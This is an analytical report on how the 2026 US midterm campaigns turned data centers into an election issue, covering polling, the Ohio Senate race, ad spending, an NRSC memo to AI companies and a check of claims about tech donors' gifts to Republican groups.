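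A poll that the firm Milltown reported in June found a closer division, with 38 percent supporting a data center near their home and 34 percent opposing it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). But 49 percent of respondents wanted a moratorium, and only 16 percent were against one. Among those who opposed data centers, just 8 percent knew of one near their home. Most were reacting to something they had heard about, which may be why the issue spread so easily from one state's campaigns to another's.

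Someone can oppose a data center and still choose a senator for other reasons. In September, only 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority, far fewer than named the cost of living, according to *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026), written for the progressive polling project Navigator Research. When Quinnipiac asked voters in June what mattered in their choice for the House, about four in ten mentioned AI data centers, according to *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer 2026). The two questions measure different things, since a voter can find many issues important but have only a few priorities.

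Politico's poll suggests that the issue gave Democrats a limited advantage. 47 percent of respondents were more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, while 36 percent were more likely to support a Republican who did. Supporting a data center hurt candidates of both parties almost equally, with 41 percent less likely to support a Republican who did so and 39 percent less likely to support a Democrat. 46 percent did not know where their own House candidate stood.

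### The case for building them

Supporters' most common argument is jobs. In Gallup's follow-up survey, 55 percent of those who favored a local data center mentioned employment and 13 percent mentioned tax revenue. The building trades unions have the most direct interest. Their national leaders say membership is growing faster than they have ever seen, Levy reported, and technology companies are putting millions of dollars into training programs. Union members often go to town council meetings to answer residents' complaints, which company executives rarely do.

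Trump also argues that the United States needs the computing power to win a technological race with China. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) likewise connects data centers with national security, and estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in projects.

The economic case has weak points. Most of the jobs are in construction, and a finished data center employs few people for its size. The tax revenue depends on how much a state gives up to attract the project. Texas alone forgoes more than $1 billion a year through its data center tax break, according to Levy. The Buckeye Institute (2026), a free-market research group in Ohio, defended that state's sales tax exemption before a legislative committee in June. It argued that manufacturers have long had a similar exemption and that taxes on business equipment raise consumer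 prices. But it also wanted closer scrutiny of local property tax breaks.

Most voters did not accept the case. Marquette Law School found that 71 percent thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*.

### Ohio: "the face of data centers"

Ohio has more than 200 data centers, and about 80 more could open by 2030, according to *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* (Downs, 2026) in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Amazon, Google and Meta have projects there. On August 17 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would put $1.5 billion into a data center in Pike County, which the developer SB Energy will own and lease to OpenAI for 20 years. Meanwhile, opponents were gathering signatures for a statewide vote on banning new data centers.

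Husted had spent years courting this industry as lieutenant governor. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic challenger, had lost Ohio's other Senate seat to Bernie Moreno in 2024. In the summer of 2026, Brown spent millions on ads calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio." One ad's narrator said Husted had "force-fed the massive energy-sucking facilities" to the state, according to WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried*.

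The ads claimed that Husted had helped give companies more than $2.5 billion in tax breaks and had caused electric bills "to spike by thousands of dollars." Husted had strongly backed the sales tax exemption, and WCPO judged it accurate that he helped bring many data centers to Ohio. The second claim looks too high for a typical household. The $29.4 billion in capacity costs that PJM's monitor attributes to data centers comes to about $440 for each person on the grid over four years, and businesses pay a large part of it.

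Brown's record was less consistent than the ads implied. About ten years earlier, he had celebrated Amazon's data center investment in central Ohio, according to an old news release cited in WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). Husted's campaign and SLF used this against him.

Husted was also changing his position. After Brown's ads began, he introduced a bill meant to make large power users pay their own costs. In late July he said the state should stop granting the tax exemption, and said of the companies, "They've earned that backlash." In his view, they had failed to explain the benefits or offer help with local energy bills. He told another interviewer that this was "not really a shift," because he had always tried to make the companies pay local property taxes. By early September he had not run an ad on the subject.

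The public polls give little sign that Brown's ads changed the race:

- In December 2025 Husted led by 49 to 46 percent, according to Emerson College Polling's *Trump Approval Underwater Among Ohio Voters* (2025).
- From May 28 to June 1, 2026, a Democratic and a Republican firm together interviewed 1,015 registered voters for Fox News' *Ohio Senate and Governor* (2026). Brown led by 8 points.
- In August Fox News found Brown ahead by 53 to 45 percent, the same 8 points, as Washington Examiner's *Sherrod Brown leads Jon Husted in Ohio Senate poll* noted.

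Brown overtook Husted between December and June, before the main summer advertising, and his lead then held steady. The ads may have kept it from shrinking. But voters in the August poll were most concerned about inflation and the cost of living, and Trump's low approval was hurting Republicans generally. Data centers were one of several reasons Husted was behind.

### Counting the advertisements

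Only a handful of campaign ads mentioned data centers in January 2026, compared with 62 in June and about 164 in August, according to an NPR analysis published by MPR News. The analysis used data from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. From January to August, campaigns and outside groups in races for governor, the House and the Senate spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centers. Over $22 million of that supported Republican candidates, and more than $21 million supported Democrats.

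The even split is largely due to one Republican primary. Candidates and groups in the Georgia governor's race spent $12.8 million on such ads. Most of the ads attacked Burt Jones, the lieutenant governor, who lost a Republican runoff in June to the healthcare billionaire Rick Jackson. Georgia accounted for more than half of all Republican spending. Elsewhere, Republicans spent less than $11 million and Democrats spent at least $18 million. Democrats also made more ads, with 127 different ones compared with 67 from Republicans.

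Senate races accounted for only about $5.3 million of the total, compared with $32 million for governors' races and $8 million for House races. Brown's side had spent millions in Ohio, so little can have gone to data center ads in other Senate races by the end of August, and talk that summer of data centers as a national Senate issue rested largely on Ohio.

Later counts show a wider Democratic lead. By late October AdImpact had recorded 579 ads about data centers in competitive races, according to Politico. Almost 80 percent came from Democrats, and virtually all of them portrayed data centers negatively.

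Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026), which covers July 1 to October 30, found "tech accountability" messages in 136 races, including 17 for the Senate. Democratic campaigns using them outnumbered Republican ones by more than four to one. The group advocates stricter rules for technology companies, and it presented the count as evidence that Democrats had found "a winning message." The count also includes much more than data centers, because staff searched television captions and online ad libraries for phrases such as "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online." The group's estimate of $60 million in spending covers these broader subjects, so it does not show that data center advertising grew by $15 million after August.

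The group warns that it probably missed some ads, because its caption search left out some stations and all streaming services. The search also covered only ads from July 1 onward, after the Georgia runoff, so it excluded the contest that had made Republican spending look equal to Democratic spending in NPR's analysis.

### The memo of August 18

On August 18, the NRSC sent leading AI companies a one-page memo headed "Ohio Data Center Risk." Axios obtained it and published parts the next day in *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies*. The committee called the Ohio race a "dead heat" and blamed data centers for Husted's trouble, describing them as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and a bigger problem than anything else in the race.

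It offered two kinds of evidence. The first was the size of Brown's ad campaign: three television ads and more than 6,000 "points," which the NRSC called over a month's worth of advertising. A point stands for 1 percent of a market's viewers seeing an ad once, so 6,000 points means the average viewer saw one of the ads about 60 times. Spending that much shows that Brown's team believed in the message, and campaigns usually test a message first.

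The other evidence was the NRSC's private polling. According to the extract in Gizmodo's *Republicans Turn to Elon Musk and AI Super PACs for a Bailout*, it had found the data center ads "significantly more effective than traditional messaging," partly because they told voters something new. Such tests usually measure how people react just after hearing a message, so they can overstate its effect in a real campaign, where voters also hear the other side and forget much of what they have seen. The steady 8-point margin in the Fox News polls is a reason to suspect that the NRSC's polling overstated the ads' effect in Ohio.

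The Fox result is also hard to reconcile with "dead heat." The NRSC may have had better numbers, since parties poll more often than broadcasters do. But it also had a reason to call the race close, because companies are more likely to spend on a race they think they can affect.

The committee then told the companies that they themselves had to change how Ohioans saw data centers, because "campaigns or party committees cannot fix the toxic brand" of a whole industry. They should explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one." The committee also suggested a political position. By "overwhelming margins," it said, Americans preferred a Republican who would allow data centers only where residents approved them in a local vote and the companies paid for their own power and water. The comparison was with a Democrat who wanted to stop all construction and so let China win the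 AI race.

Brown's campaign said that Ohioans should decide whether their communities get data centers, which is close to the position the NRSC recommended for Republicans. The poll compared the popular Republican answer with a total ban, which Brown had not proposed, so it could not show how Husted would do against him.

The memo ended by warning that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one," and the campaign against data centers would "expand far beyond Ohio." This was the committee's strongest argument, because it applied even to companies with no interest in which party held the seat. But the warning was already partly out of date. Hochul, a Democrat, had halted large new data centers in New York in July, and Abbott had turned against parts of the industry in Texas before Ohio voted.

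### A request for money?

Several people who read the memo took it as an appeal for outside spending. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), called it a "desperate plea" for the industry to pay for an advertising campaign. Gizmodo reported that Katie Harbath, who used to work at the NRSC, called it a "bat signal to outside groups" and said she had never seen anything like it. Brown's campaign manager said Husted was "begging his special-interest buddies and corporate friends" for a bailout.

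Lisa Desjardins offered a second interpretation in PBS NewsHour's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. She thought the committee was trying to shift blame from Republican candidates to the technology companies. Both interpretations can be right, because a party that expects to lose a seat has reason to ask for help and to prepare an excuse.

The published passages contain a request to change public opinion but none for a donation to the NRSC, which could not have accepted one from a company. But changing the minds of millions of Ohioans in eleven weeks would require a great deal of advertising, so this was in effect a request for money. A company could meet it by donating to SLF or by paying for ads that praised data centers without naming Husted, which would still help him if they worked.

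An unnamed Republican operative blamed the party's own groups, the NRSC in particular, rather than the companies. The operative told Axios that these groups had spent months raising money from technology companies while doing little to protect candidates from the attacks. "Maybe they should stop trying to shake down these tech companies," the operative said, and start spending what they had already raised from them.

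The complaint comes from one anonymous person, who may have had a rival client or a grudge. It doesn't give amounts or make clear which groups had the money. Any company money at the NRSC would have to be gifts from people at the companies or from company PACs. MAGA Inc.'s large unspent balance in March supports the general point that Republican groups had cash in reserve. The complaint is also relevant to the later reports about technology money, because it is evidence that Republican fundraisers were already asking the industry for money well before the last weeks of the campaign.

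The operative also criticized the companies, saying their communications teams were "used to fluffy ads" and did not know how to fight. Hochul objected to the memo for a different reason, telling Axios that it was "wildly inappropriate" for senators to advise companies on marketing their products.

### The industry's campaigns

On August 31, Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, announced a campaign supporting data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group said it was focusing on the issue rather than particular races, and Axios reported that it planned to expand the campaign as states prepared bills for 2027. The timing, less than two weeks after the NRSC's memo, and the choice of Ohio suggest a response to the committee, although Kansas and Wisconsin had contested races for governor in which data centers were an issue.

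The group had roughly $50 million on hand, more than all campaigns and outside groups had spent on data center ads from January to August. It was unclear how much of that the group would spend before the election, because the money was also meant for research, public education and local organizing. The source of most of the money is undisclosed. Leading the Future reported giving $500,000, about 1 percent of the total.

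Build American AI held up Abbott's new approach in Texas as a model because he wanted companies to pay for the infrastructure they use. It did not defend the old terms on which states had welcomed data centers. It also announced a super PAC called Building the Future to support state and federal candidates who shared its views and oppose those who did not. The super PAC would let the network reward or punish politicians over data centers, much as Leading the Future did over AI regulation.

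The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, has been setting up its state groups since 2024 under an organization called America Connects, so they cannot have been a response to the memo. One message in the groups' ads, Sludge reported, was that data centers across the nation "are paying their own energy costs." Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, disputes this. He says that in most cases before regulators, the companies do not cover the cost of building new power plants, and that some agreements on transmission lines pass costs on to all customers.

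Seven large companies, including Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, had also signed Trump's voluntary pledge to cover the costs their data centers impose on the grid. Industry officials told Axios they expected to win people over one town at a time through job training, community funds and similar pledges, which was a slower approach than the NRSC had in mind. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya blamed the industry itself, saying it had "failed miserably in doing the basics" of explaining its case.

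### Trump defends data centers and Republican candidates turn

Trump agreed with the NRSC that data centers had an image problem. On August 19, the day the memo became public, he said they could use "a little public relations help." But he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a data center, because of the jobs and the taxes. Bedayn and colleagues observed that no candidate in a competitive race was making that argument. Within days, the Democratic candidate for governor of Nevada was quoting his remark against the Republican incumbent.

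Trump called Abbott's change of course a mistake but was more tolerant in general, saying, "if a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me," according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026). Republican officials told the newspaper they were advising candidates to do what suited their communities rather than giving them a single national message. In October Trump suggested that developers pay a "dividend" to the places where they build.

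Many Republicans had already begun to move. Political Wire's *Republicans Scramble to Remake Stance on Data Centers* (2026) quotes a Semafor report, published around the same day as the memo, that a growing number were calling for "guardrails" and an end to tax breaks. Their new positions ranged widely:

| Candidate | Race | Change or position |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Rogers | Senate, Michigan | Supported a one-year moratorium in his state |
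| Ken Paxton | Senate, Texas | Backed Abbott's pause on grid approvals for new data centers |
| Greg Abbott | Governor, Texas | Boasted in 2025 that Texas was "the epicenter of AI development"; in 2026 sought to end tax breaks |
| Tom Tiffany | Governor, Wisconsin | Called data centers "exciting new technology" in January; by August was attacking "Data Center David Crowley," his opponent |
| Vivek Ramaswamy | Governor, Ohio | Promised to halt approvals until a new law on data centers took effect |
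| Tom Barrett | House, Michigan | Ran an ad saying he had stood up to his own party on data centers |
| Chuck Gray | House, Wyoming | Won his primary after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban |

Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) presented the statements by Rogers, Barrett and Abbott as responses to the memo. That is plausible for Rogers and Barrett, who spoke out within days of it, but wrong for Abbott, who was publicizing an earlier order. Ramaswamy had also made his promise earlier in August. Candidates were reading the same polls as the NRSC and knew what voters thought without the memo.

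Democrats made similar shifts. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had been "proud" of a $20 billion Amazon project in 2025. On August 18 he signed an order that he called the nation's strictest set of guardrails, then attacked his Republican opponent as the "number one fan of data centers." A memo from Climate Power, a group that backs Democrats, advised the party's campaign committees to use the issue because public opinion was "cratering," according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026).

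The Republican turn put technology donors in an awkward position because money for the party's Senate campaign could now help elect Rogers, who wanted to stop new data centers in Michigan for a year, or Paxton, who supported a pause in Texas. A donor who cared only about getting data centers built would have had to believe that a Republican majority would help the industry more than its candidates' positions would hurt it. Speaker Mike Johnson gave donors some reason to believe this. He warned that a broad moratorium was "a dangerous prospect" while campaigning with Barrett in Michigan. But the next day Barrett began airing his ad against giving taxpayers' money to data centers.

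## What the October 2026 filings and reports showed about the Republican groups

Jesse Valentine wrote in the National Memo that some of the biggest groups behind Republican Senate candidates were "bankrolled by entities pushing for more data center development." Valentine named the NRSC, SLF and MAGA Inc. and wrote that they had "collectively received millions from Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, and other major data center proponents."

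The article's photograph shows Greg Brockman, and its tags name Brockman, OpenAI, Elon Musk and Andreessen Horowitz, but not Amazon or Meta. This suggests that most of the money came from the people and companies tagged.

### Technology gifts to each group

The table lists gifts from technology companies and their executives that public sources connect with one of the three groups. It leaves out companies that deal only in cryptocurrency.

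| Group | Donor | Date | Amount | Kind of gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRSC | Marc Andreessen | February and May 2025 | $164,767 | Executive gift |
| NRSC | Marc Andreessen | February 2026 | $50,000 | Executive gift |
| NRSC | Others at Andreessen Horowitz | By April 2026 | $264,767 | Probably executive gifts |
| NRSC | Amazon, Meta, OpenAI | – | None | Company gifts are illegal |
| SLF | Elon Musk | June 2025 | $5 million | Executive gift |
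| SLF | Elon Musk | December 2025 | $5 million | Executive gift |
| SLF | Marc Andreessen | March 19, 2026 | $750,000 | Executive gift |
| SLF | Others at Andreessen Horowitz | By April 2026 | $1 million | Probably executive gifts |
| SLF | Elon Musk | September 9, 2026 | $75 million | Executive gift |
| SLF | Elon Musk | September 23, 2026 | $83 million | Executive gift |
| SLF | Amazon, Meta, OpenAI | – | None found | – |
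| MAGA Inc. | Tools for Humanity | January 2025 | $5 million | Company gift |
| MAGA Inc. | AMD | First half of 2025 | $1 million | Company gift |
| MAGA Inc. | Marc Andreessen | February and March 2025 | $3 million | Executive gift |
| MAGA Inc. | Others at Andreessen Horowitz | By April 2026 | $3 million | Unclear |
| MAGA Inc. | Elon Musk | June 2025 | $5 million | Executive gift |
| MAGA Inc. | Greg and Anna Brockman | September 2025 | $25 million | Executive gift |
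| MAGA Inc. | Amazon, Meta, OpenAI | – | None found | – |

Amazon, Meta and OpenAI do not appear in any of the published counts as corporate donors to the three groups. The evidence that none of them gave corporate money to MAGA Inc. is strong up to March 2026, because the two company gifts in the table account for everything that Public Citizen attributes to Big Tech and AI companies. The evidence for SLF is a little weaker, because Public Citizen's tally leaves a little over $2 million in industry money that could have gone to SLF or other federal super PACs.

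Amazon sells cloud computing to federal agencies, so the ban on contributions from federal contractors may bar it from giving to a super PAC. Its PAC is separate from the company and gave $859,000 to campaigns in this election cycle, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses FEC data. The PACs of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also gave a combined $2.2 million to other political committees. That category can include both parties' committees and the fundraising committees run by individual members of Congress, so only part of the money can have gone to the NRSC. Even if the PACs of Amazon and Meta had each given the NRSC the legal maximum in both years, the total would have been only $420,000.

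Meta put its large sums into state politics, where Public Citizen counts $65 million. Andreessen, a longtime member of Meta's board, personally gave almost $4 million to the NRSC, SLF and MAGA Inc. He is the only link between Meta and millions of dollars for the three groups, but calling this Meta's money would be a stretch, because he runs an investment firm with its own large stake in AI policy. Tech Influence Watch also lists a $5,000 gift from Andreessen to Meta's PAC in December 2025.

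The connection with OpenAI is much closer. The Brockmans' $25 million and the $5 million from Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity add up to $30 million for MAGA Inc. from OpenAI's two most senior leaders or a business one of them co-founded. OpenAI regards such gifts as personal, but some customers were not satisfied with that distinction. The Brockmans' gifts set off a boycott called QuitGPT, whose organizers say 700,000 people have pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?*

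### The Andreessen Horowitz gifts to SLF and the NRSC

The new dates remove most of the doubt about whether the firm's money went to SLF or to the House Republicans' super PAC. Tech Influence Watch gives the exact date and amount of a personal gift from Andreessen to SLF. Public Citizen's count would leave out this gift because it covers company gifts.

The size of the gift also fits. In early April, Follow the Crypto listed only $250,000 to SLF from the firm and its partners, and a later version listed $1.75 million. The $1.5 million increase is exactly twice Andreessen's $750,000, so a second partner, most likely Ben Horowitz, probably gave the same amount.

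Andreessen's gifts to the NRSC show how a rich donor can give a party committee more than the limit on its main account. In February 2025, Andreessen gave the NRSC $14,767 and, on the same day, gave the Democrats' Senate committee $14,766. A further $29,533 to the NRSC that May brought the total to $44,300, the most one person could give its main account that year. Another $120,467 given on the same day in May must have gone to the committee's accounts for legal costs or buildings. In February 2026, when a new annual limit applied, Andreessen gave the NRSC another $44,300, plus $5,700.

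### SLF's record quarter

SLF filed its July to September report with the FEC on October 15. The group took in $272.9 million, including $209.7 million from donors, according to 金融界's *马斯克助力，美共和党参议院选举基金创下季度筹款纪录* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. SLF ended the quarter with more than $155 million in cash. The article does not explain the remaining $63.2 million SLF took in. Super PACs also report refunds, interest and transfers from allied committees, so some of it may not have been new money.

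SLF had never raised so much in a quarter. Its previous record was about $216 million, in the last three months of 2020. In the third quarters of 2022 and 2024 it raised $111 million and nearly $116 million.

Musk gave $158 million of the 2026 total. Without that money SLF would have taken in $114.9 million, almost the same as in the third quarter of 2024. So the filing shows no general rush of donors to SLF in the months when data centers became a Senate issue.

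| Total | Amount | Musk's part | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLF's receipts, January 2025 to March 2026 | $175.4 million | $10 million | 5.7% |
| SLF's receipts, July to September 2026 | $272.9 million | $158 million | 58% |
| SLF's money from donors, July to September 2026 | $209.7 million | $158 million | 75% |

The 58 percent matches the figure in Common Dreams' *Elon Musk Becomes Senate Leadership Fund's Main Donor In Quarter Three* (2026). But 75 percent is a better measure of how much SLF depended on Musk, because it excludes receipts that may not have been donations. Musk's $168 million was at most about 37 percent of SLF's receipts from January 2025 to September 2026, which totaled at least $448.3 million without counting anything it raised from April to June.

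The New York Times first reported Musk's total giving shortly before the filing, and Andrew Romeo, a spokesperson for Musk's super PAC, America PAC, confirmed the numbers, according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). Musk had given more than $276 million since July. Apart from the $158 million for SLF, he gave $76 million to America PAC, which was running a large operation to get Republicans to vote, and $10 million to Lone Star Liberty PAC, which supported Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate in Texas.

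Romeo told the Times that the money had given Republicans "a fighting chance to defy history." Lauren French, a spokesperson for the Democrats' Senate Majority PAC, said that Republicans were "hoping to buy these elections" to make up for the unpopularity of their candidates, the president and the economy. Neither mentioned data centers in these remarks. Senate Majority PAC raised $151 million from all its donors in the quarter, a record for the group but less than Musk's $158 million.

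### How Musk's money reached the Texas race

News reports conflicted on how Musk paid the $158 million. 金融界 reported that he gave it to SLF through a political action committee set up in Texas to support Paxton. CNN instead read the filings as showing that Musk gave SLF $75 million on September 9 and $83 million on September 23, and that SLF passed a matching sum to a group called Texas PAC in the days after each payment, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's $158 million GOP donations revealed in new federal election filings* (2026).

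CNN's version is almost certainly right. *The Corporations and Billionaires Bankrolling the GOP's Fight for the Senate* (Moore, 2026) lists Musk himself as SLF's largest donor, with $168 million, and describes Texas PAC as one of several committees that received money from SLF. That total also equals the $158 million plus the $10 million Musk gave SLF in 2025. If the money had gone through Texas PAC, SLF would have had to report Texas PAC as its source.

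Texas PAC's spending supports the same conclusion. The News International reported that the PAC spent more than $77 million on advertisements in September and expected to spend nearly $160 million for Paxton by Election Day. It could hardly have done that if it had given $158 million away. 金融界 probably reversed the payer and the recipient, since it has the right amounts and the right two committees.

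Because of the order of the payments, voters who looked up Texas PAC's donors would have found SLF listed for this money, and would have needed SLF's separate report to find Musk. Both reports were public by mid-October, before the election.

It also means that SLF kept very little of Musk's September money for itself. Counting the gift to Lone Star Liberty PAC, about $168 million of the $276 million Musk gave after July went to one Senate race. That was more than Paxton's opponent, the Democrat James Talarico, had raised in his whole campaign. Talarico had collected over $134 million since September 2025, largely in small donations, including a record $64 million in the third quarter. (Candidates pay lower rates for television time than super PACs do, so Paxton's side did not get as much more airtime as the dollar figures suggest.)

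Republicans in other states may still have benefited. If SLF would otherwise have paid to defend the Texas seat, Musk's gift let it keep other donors' money for states such as Ohio. The filings can't show what SLF would have done, but it had $155 million in cash at the end of September, which suggests it had plenty left for other races.

### The picture with and without Musk

The size of the industry's support depends largely on whether Musk counts as a data center donor. He gave $173 million, or 82 percent, of the about $212 million in gifts listed in the first table.

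| Group | Technology money with Musk | Without Musk |
|---|---|---|
| NRSC | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| SLF | $169.8 million | $1.8 million |
| MAGA Inc. | $42 million | $37 million |
| Total | $212.2 million | $39.2 million |

If Musk is included, SLF received by far the most technology money, and industry donors gave most of what it raised from donors in the third quarter. Excluding him leaves $39.2 million in technology money, very little of which went to SLF. Almost two thirds of that total was a single $25 million gift from the Brockmans to MAGA Inc. in September 2025.

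A list of data center backers that includes Brockman should also include Musk. He runs SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. xAI builds very large data centers, so a national campaign against them would threaten a business in which Musk has a large personal stake. Axios reported that xAI was also one of the seven companies that signed Trump's pledge on grid costs.

But Musk may not have given on behalf of his data center business. He also has rocket, car and social media companies, and The News International noted his significant business interests in Texas. He was already a major Republican donor before the backlash, whereas the Brockmans had hardly given before and linked their donations to AI. Their $25 million is therefore better evidence of what the AI industry wanted than Musk's much larger sum.

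Including Musk also doesn't support the part of Valentine's sentence that names Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, because he has no role at any of them. Confirmed company gifts still total only $6 million, or 3 percent of the $212 million, and came from an eye-scanning company and a chipmaker.

### What Tech Influence Watch counted

The writer Molly White runs Tech Influence Watch, whose totals cover companies and their executives. White began with crypto and added AI because she thought the two industries' political groups, which share backers and staff, had become "increasingly the same operation." By August 2026, the site's *Beneficiaries* listed more than $423 million for 960 federal recipients.

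| Recipient | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SLF | $6.74 million | $17.24 million |
| NRSC | $2.01 million | $3.07 million |
| NRSC Victory | $1.05 million | $3.11 million |
| Senate Majority PAC (Democratic) | $4.70 million | $5.45 million |
| Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee | $2.10 million | $2.20 million |

NRSC Victory is a joint fundraising committee, which collects large checks and divides the money among its member committees. Some of its $3.11 million may therefore be included in the NRSC's $3.07 million, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice. The site has no separate total for MAGA Inc. It seems to count gifts to that group under Donald Trump, whose total was $183.3 million in August, but that sum may also include gifts to other committees that support him.

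The SLF figure rose by $10.5 million between the June and August versions of the list, probably because the site started to count Musk as a technology donor and added his 2025 gifts to SLF all at once, not because donations surged over the summer. Two other totals fit this explanation. In June the site showed just $1,000 for Nate Morris, a candidate in Kentucky's Republican Senate primary, although Musk had already put $10 million behind him. By August the figure for Morris was $10.05 million. The total for the House Republicans' super PAC, to which Musk had also given $10 million by April, rose by exactly $10 million.

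Other changes in the list support this reading. The total for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, fell by $45 million. New donations could not have lowered it, so White must have changed what the site counted or how it matched gifts to recipients.

If Musk accounts for $10 million of SLF's August total, all other crypto and AI donors had given it about $7.2 million. At least $1.24 million of that was crypto money, since Public Citizen lists $740,000 from Crypto.com and $500,000 from Coinbase. Another $1.75 million came from Andreessen Horowitz and its partners, who invest in both industries. That leaves at most $4.3 million from the remaining crypto and AI donors.

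Senate Majority PAC, SLF's Democratic rival, had received $5.45 million from the donors the site tracks. Apart from Musk, crypto and AI donors gave the main Republican and Democratic Senate super PACs fairly similar amounts. The NRSC had received about 40 percent more from these donors than its Democratic counterpart, but the difference was less than $900,000.

These totals exclude Musk's September gifts. Adding them would raise SLF's August figure from $17 million to $175 million, and about 96 percent of that would be from Musk.

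### How well the article's claim holds up

Valentine's claim is true if "OpenAI" can mean the company's president and "other major data center proponents" can mean Musk and the partners at Andreessen Horowitz. In that case, "millions" is an understatement. If the claim is about the companies themselves, it does not hold for OpenAI and has no visible support for Amazon or Meta. Neither Amazon, Meta nor any of the three Republican groups is known to have replied publicly to the article.

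Some company money could still be missing from the records. Public Citizen's count ends in March and the Tech Influence Watch list in August, so neither would include a check that Amazon or Meta wrote to SLF in September. SLF's donors other than Musk gave it $51.7 million in the third quarter. One Nation, an SLF affiliate that does not disclose its donors, had also given it $133 million by early November, according to Moore. The original donors of that money could include companies in technology or any other industry.

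Valentine's word "bankrolled" fits SLF in the third quarter if Musk counts as a data center donor, but it doesn't fit MAGA Inc. The technology gifts in the table make up 12 percent of the $342 million MAGA Inc. had raised by the end of March. Crypto companies had given it more, $56.2 million or 16 percent. Its other large donors included Diane Hendricks, a billionaire who gave as much as the Brockmans, and the pipeline company Energy Transfer Partners, which gave $12.5 million.

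Limits on each donor prevent the NRSC from depending on one person as SLF depended on Musk. Tech Influence Watch's figure of $3.07 million shows that fundraisers had some success with the two industries. That fits the Republican operative's complaint in August that the party's groups had spent months asking technology companies for money. But $3.07 million is small compared with the tens of millions that a single competitive Senate race attracted in 2026.

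Musk gave $158 million of the $212 million in the table after the NRSC sent its memo to AI companies on August 18. Every other gift dates from April 2026 or earlier. The article's headline, "Fearing Data Center Backlash, Tech Oligarchs Pour Millions Into GOP Campaign," describes donations in the weeks before the election, so among the gifts in the table it fits only Musk's.

Even the increase in the NRSC's total from June to August came too early to be a response to the party's warning memo. Committees did not have to report August gifts until September 20 at the earliest, so the August list mostly or entirely reflects gifts made by the end of July. Those donors may already have been worried about data centers, since Sherrod Brown's ads in Ohio were running by then.

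Salon's *Data center backlash is panicking tech oligarchs ahead of midterms* (2026) attributed technology money to fear before Valentine did. It appeared on September 2, a week before Musk's first large payment to SLF. The timing of that payment is the best evidence for the theory. Three weeks earlier, the NRSC's memo had asked the industry for help, and Musk, who owns one of the industry's largest companies, then gave more than anybody else had.

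The best evidence against the idea that fear for the data center business drove the donation is where the money went. Musk's $158 million paid for ads supporting Paxton, who had backed a pause on grid approvals for new data centers in Texas, while the memo was about Ohio. A donor worried about data centers would more naturally have spent the money on Jon Husted, whose defeat the NRSC expected politicians to read as a warning, or on persuading voters that data centers were good for them. Musk may have cared about a Republican majority and thought Texas was the seat most worth protecting, but a donor with that goal doesn't need to be afraid of the backlash. The Associated Press reported that Republicans were facing large losses because of high prices, the war with Iran and frustration with Trump, which was reason enough for a committed Republican donor to give.

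MAGA Inc. and an offshoot called No Going Back spent $89.2 million on Senate races, mainly in Michigan, New Hampshire and Texas, according to Moore. If the Brockmans' money helped pay for the spending in Michigan, it supported Mike Rogers, who wanted a one-year halt to the kind of construction OpenAI depends on. But they gave it in September 2025, well before Rogers took that position, and had no control over how MAGA Inc. would use it.

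Brockman told WIRED that his political spending was about AI policy, not party, and connected it with OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures," Attack of the Fanboy reported. Donors have reasons to describe their motives in flattering terms, and "AI policy" could easily include permission to build data centers. Still, his explanation fits the fact that the couple gave as much to Leading the Future, which backs both parties, as to MAGA Inc.

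Andreessen Horowitz also put most of its money elsewhere. The New York Times calculated that the firm and its two founders had given $115.5 million, according to Public Citizen. Follow the Crypto lists $8.2 million for the NRSC, SLF and MAGA Inc., about 7 percent of that total. Moore found that Fairshake, which the firm helps fund, spent $56.6 million to help Husted in Ohio. That was far more technology money than anyone can trace to the Ohio race through the three groups in Valentine's article. But it came from a cryptocurrency network, and crypto groups had already worked against Brown in 2024, before data centers were an issue in Senate campaigns.

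Build American AI's campaign in defense of data centers is the clearest case of money spent because of the backlash. The group chose states where the industry had projects at stake, including Wisconsin, which had no Senate election in 2026. OpenAI was planning a large data center in central Ohio and a $15 billion one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and many more projects were planned in Kansas, according to Sludge.

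## Groups in both parties that attacked data centers while taking the industry's money

The day after the National Memo's article appeared, the investigative site Sludge published a report on the Democratic side, *House Dems’ Super PAC Attacks Republicans Over Data Center Money* (Shaw, 2026). According to the report, HMP had spent the last weeks of the campaign attacking Republicans over data center money while accepting over $10 million from people with a financial stake in building data centers. The ads started on September 22 and ran in at least nine House races. Shaw wrote that HMP cast data center developers as a "reviled villain" while executives and investors from the same business helped pay for its campaign to win the House.

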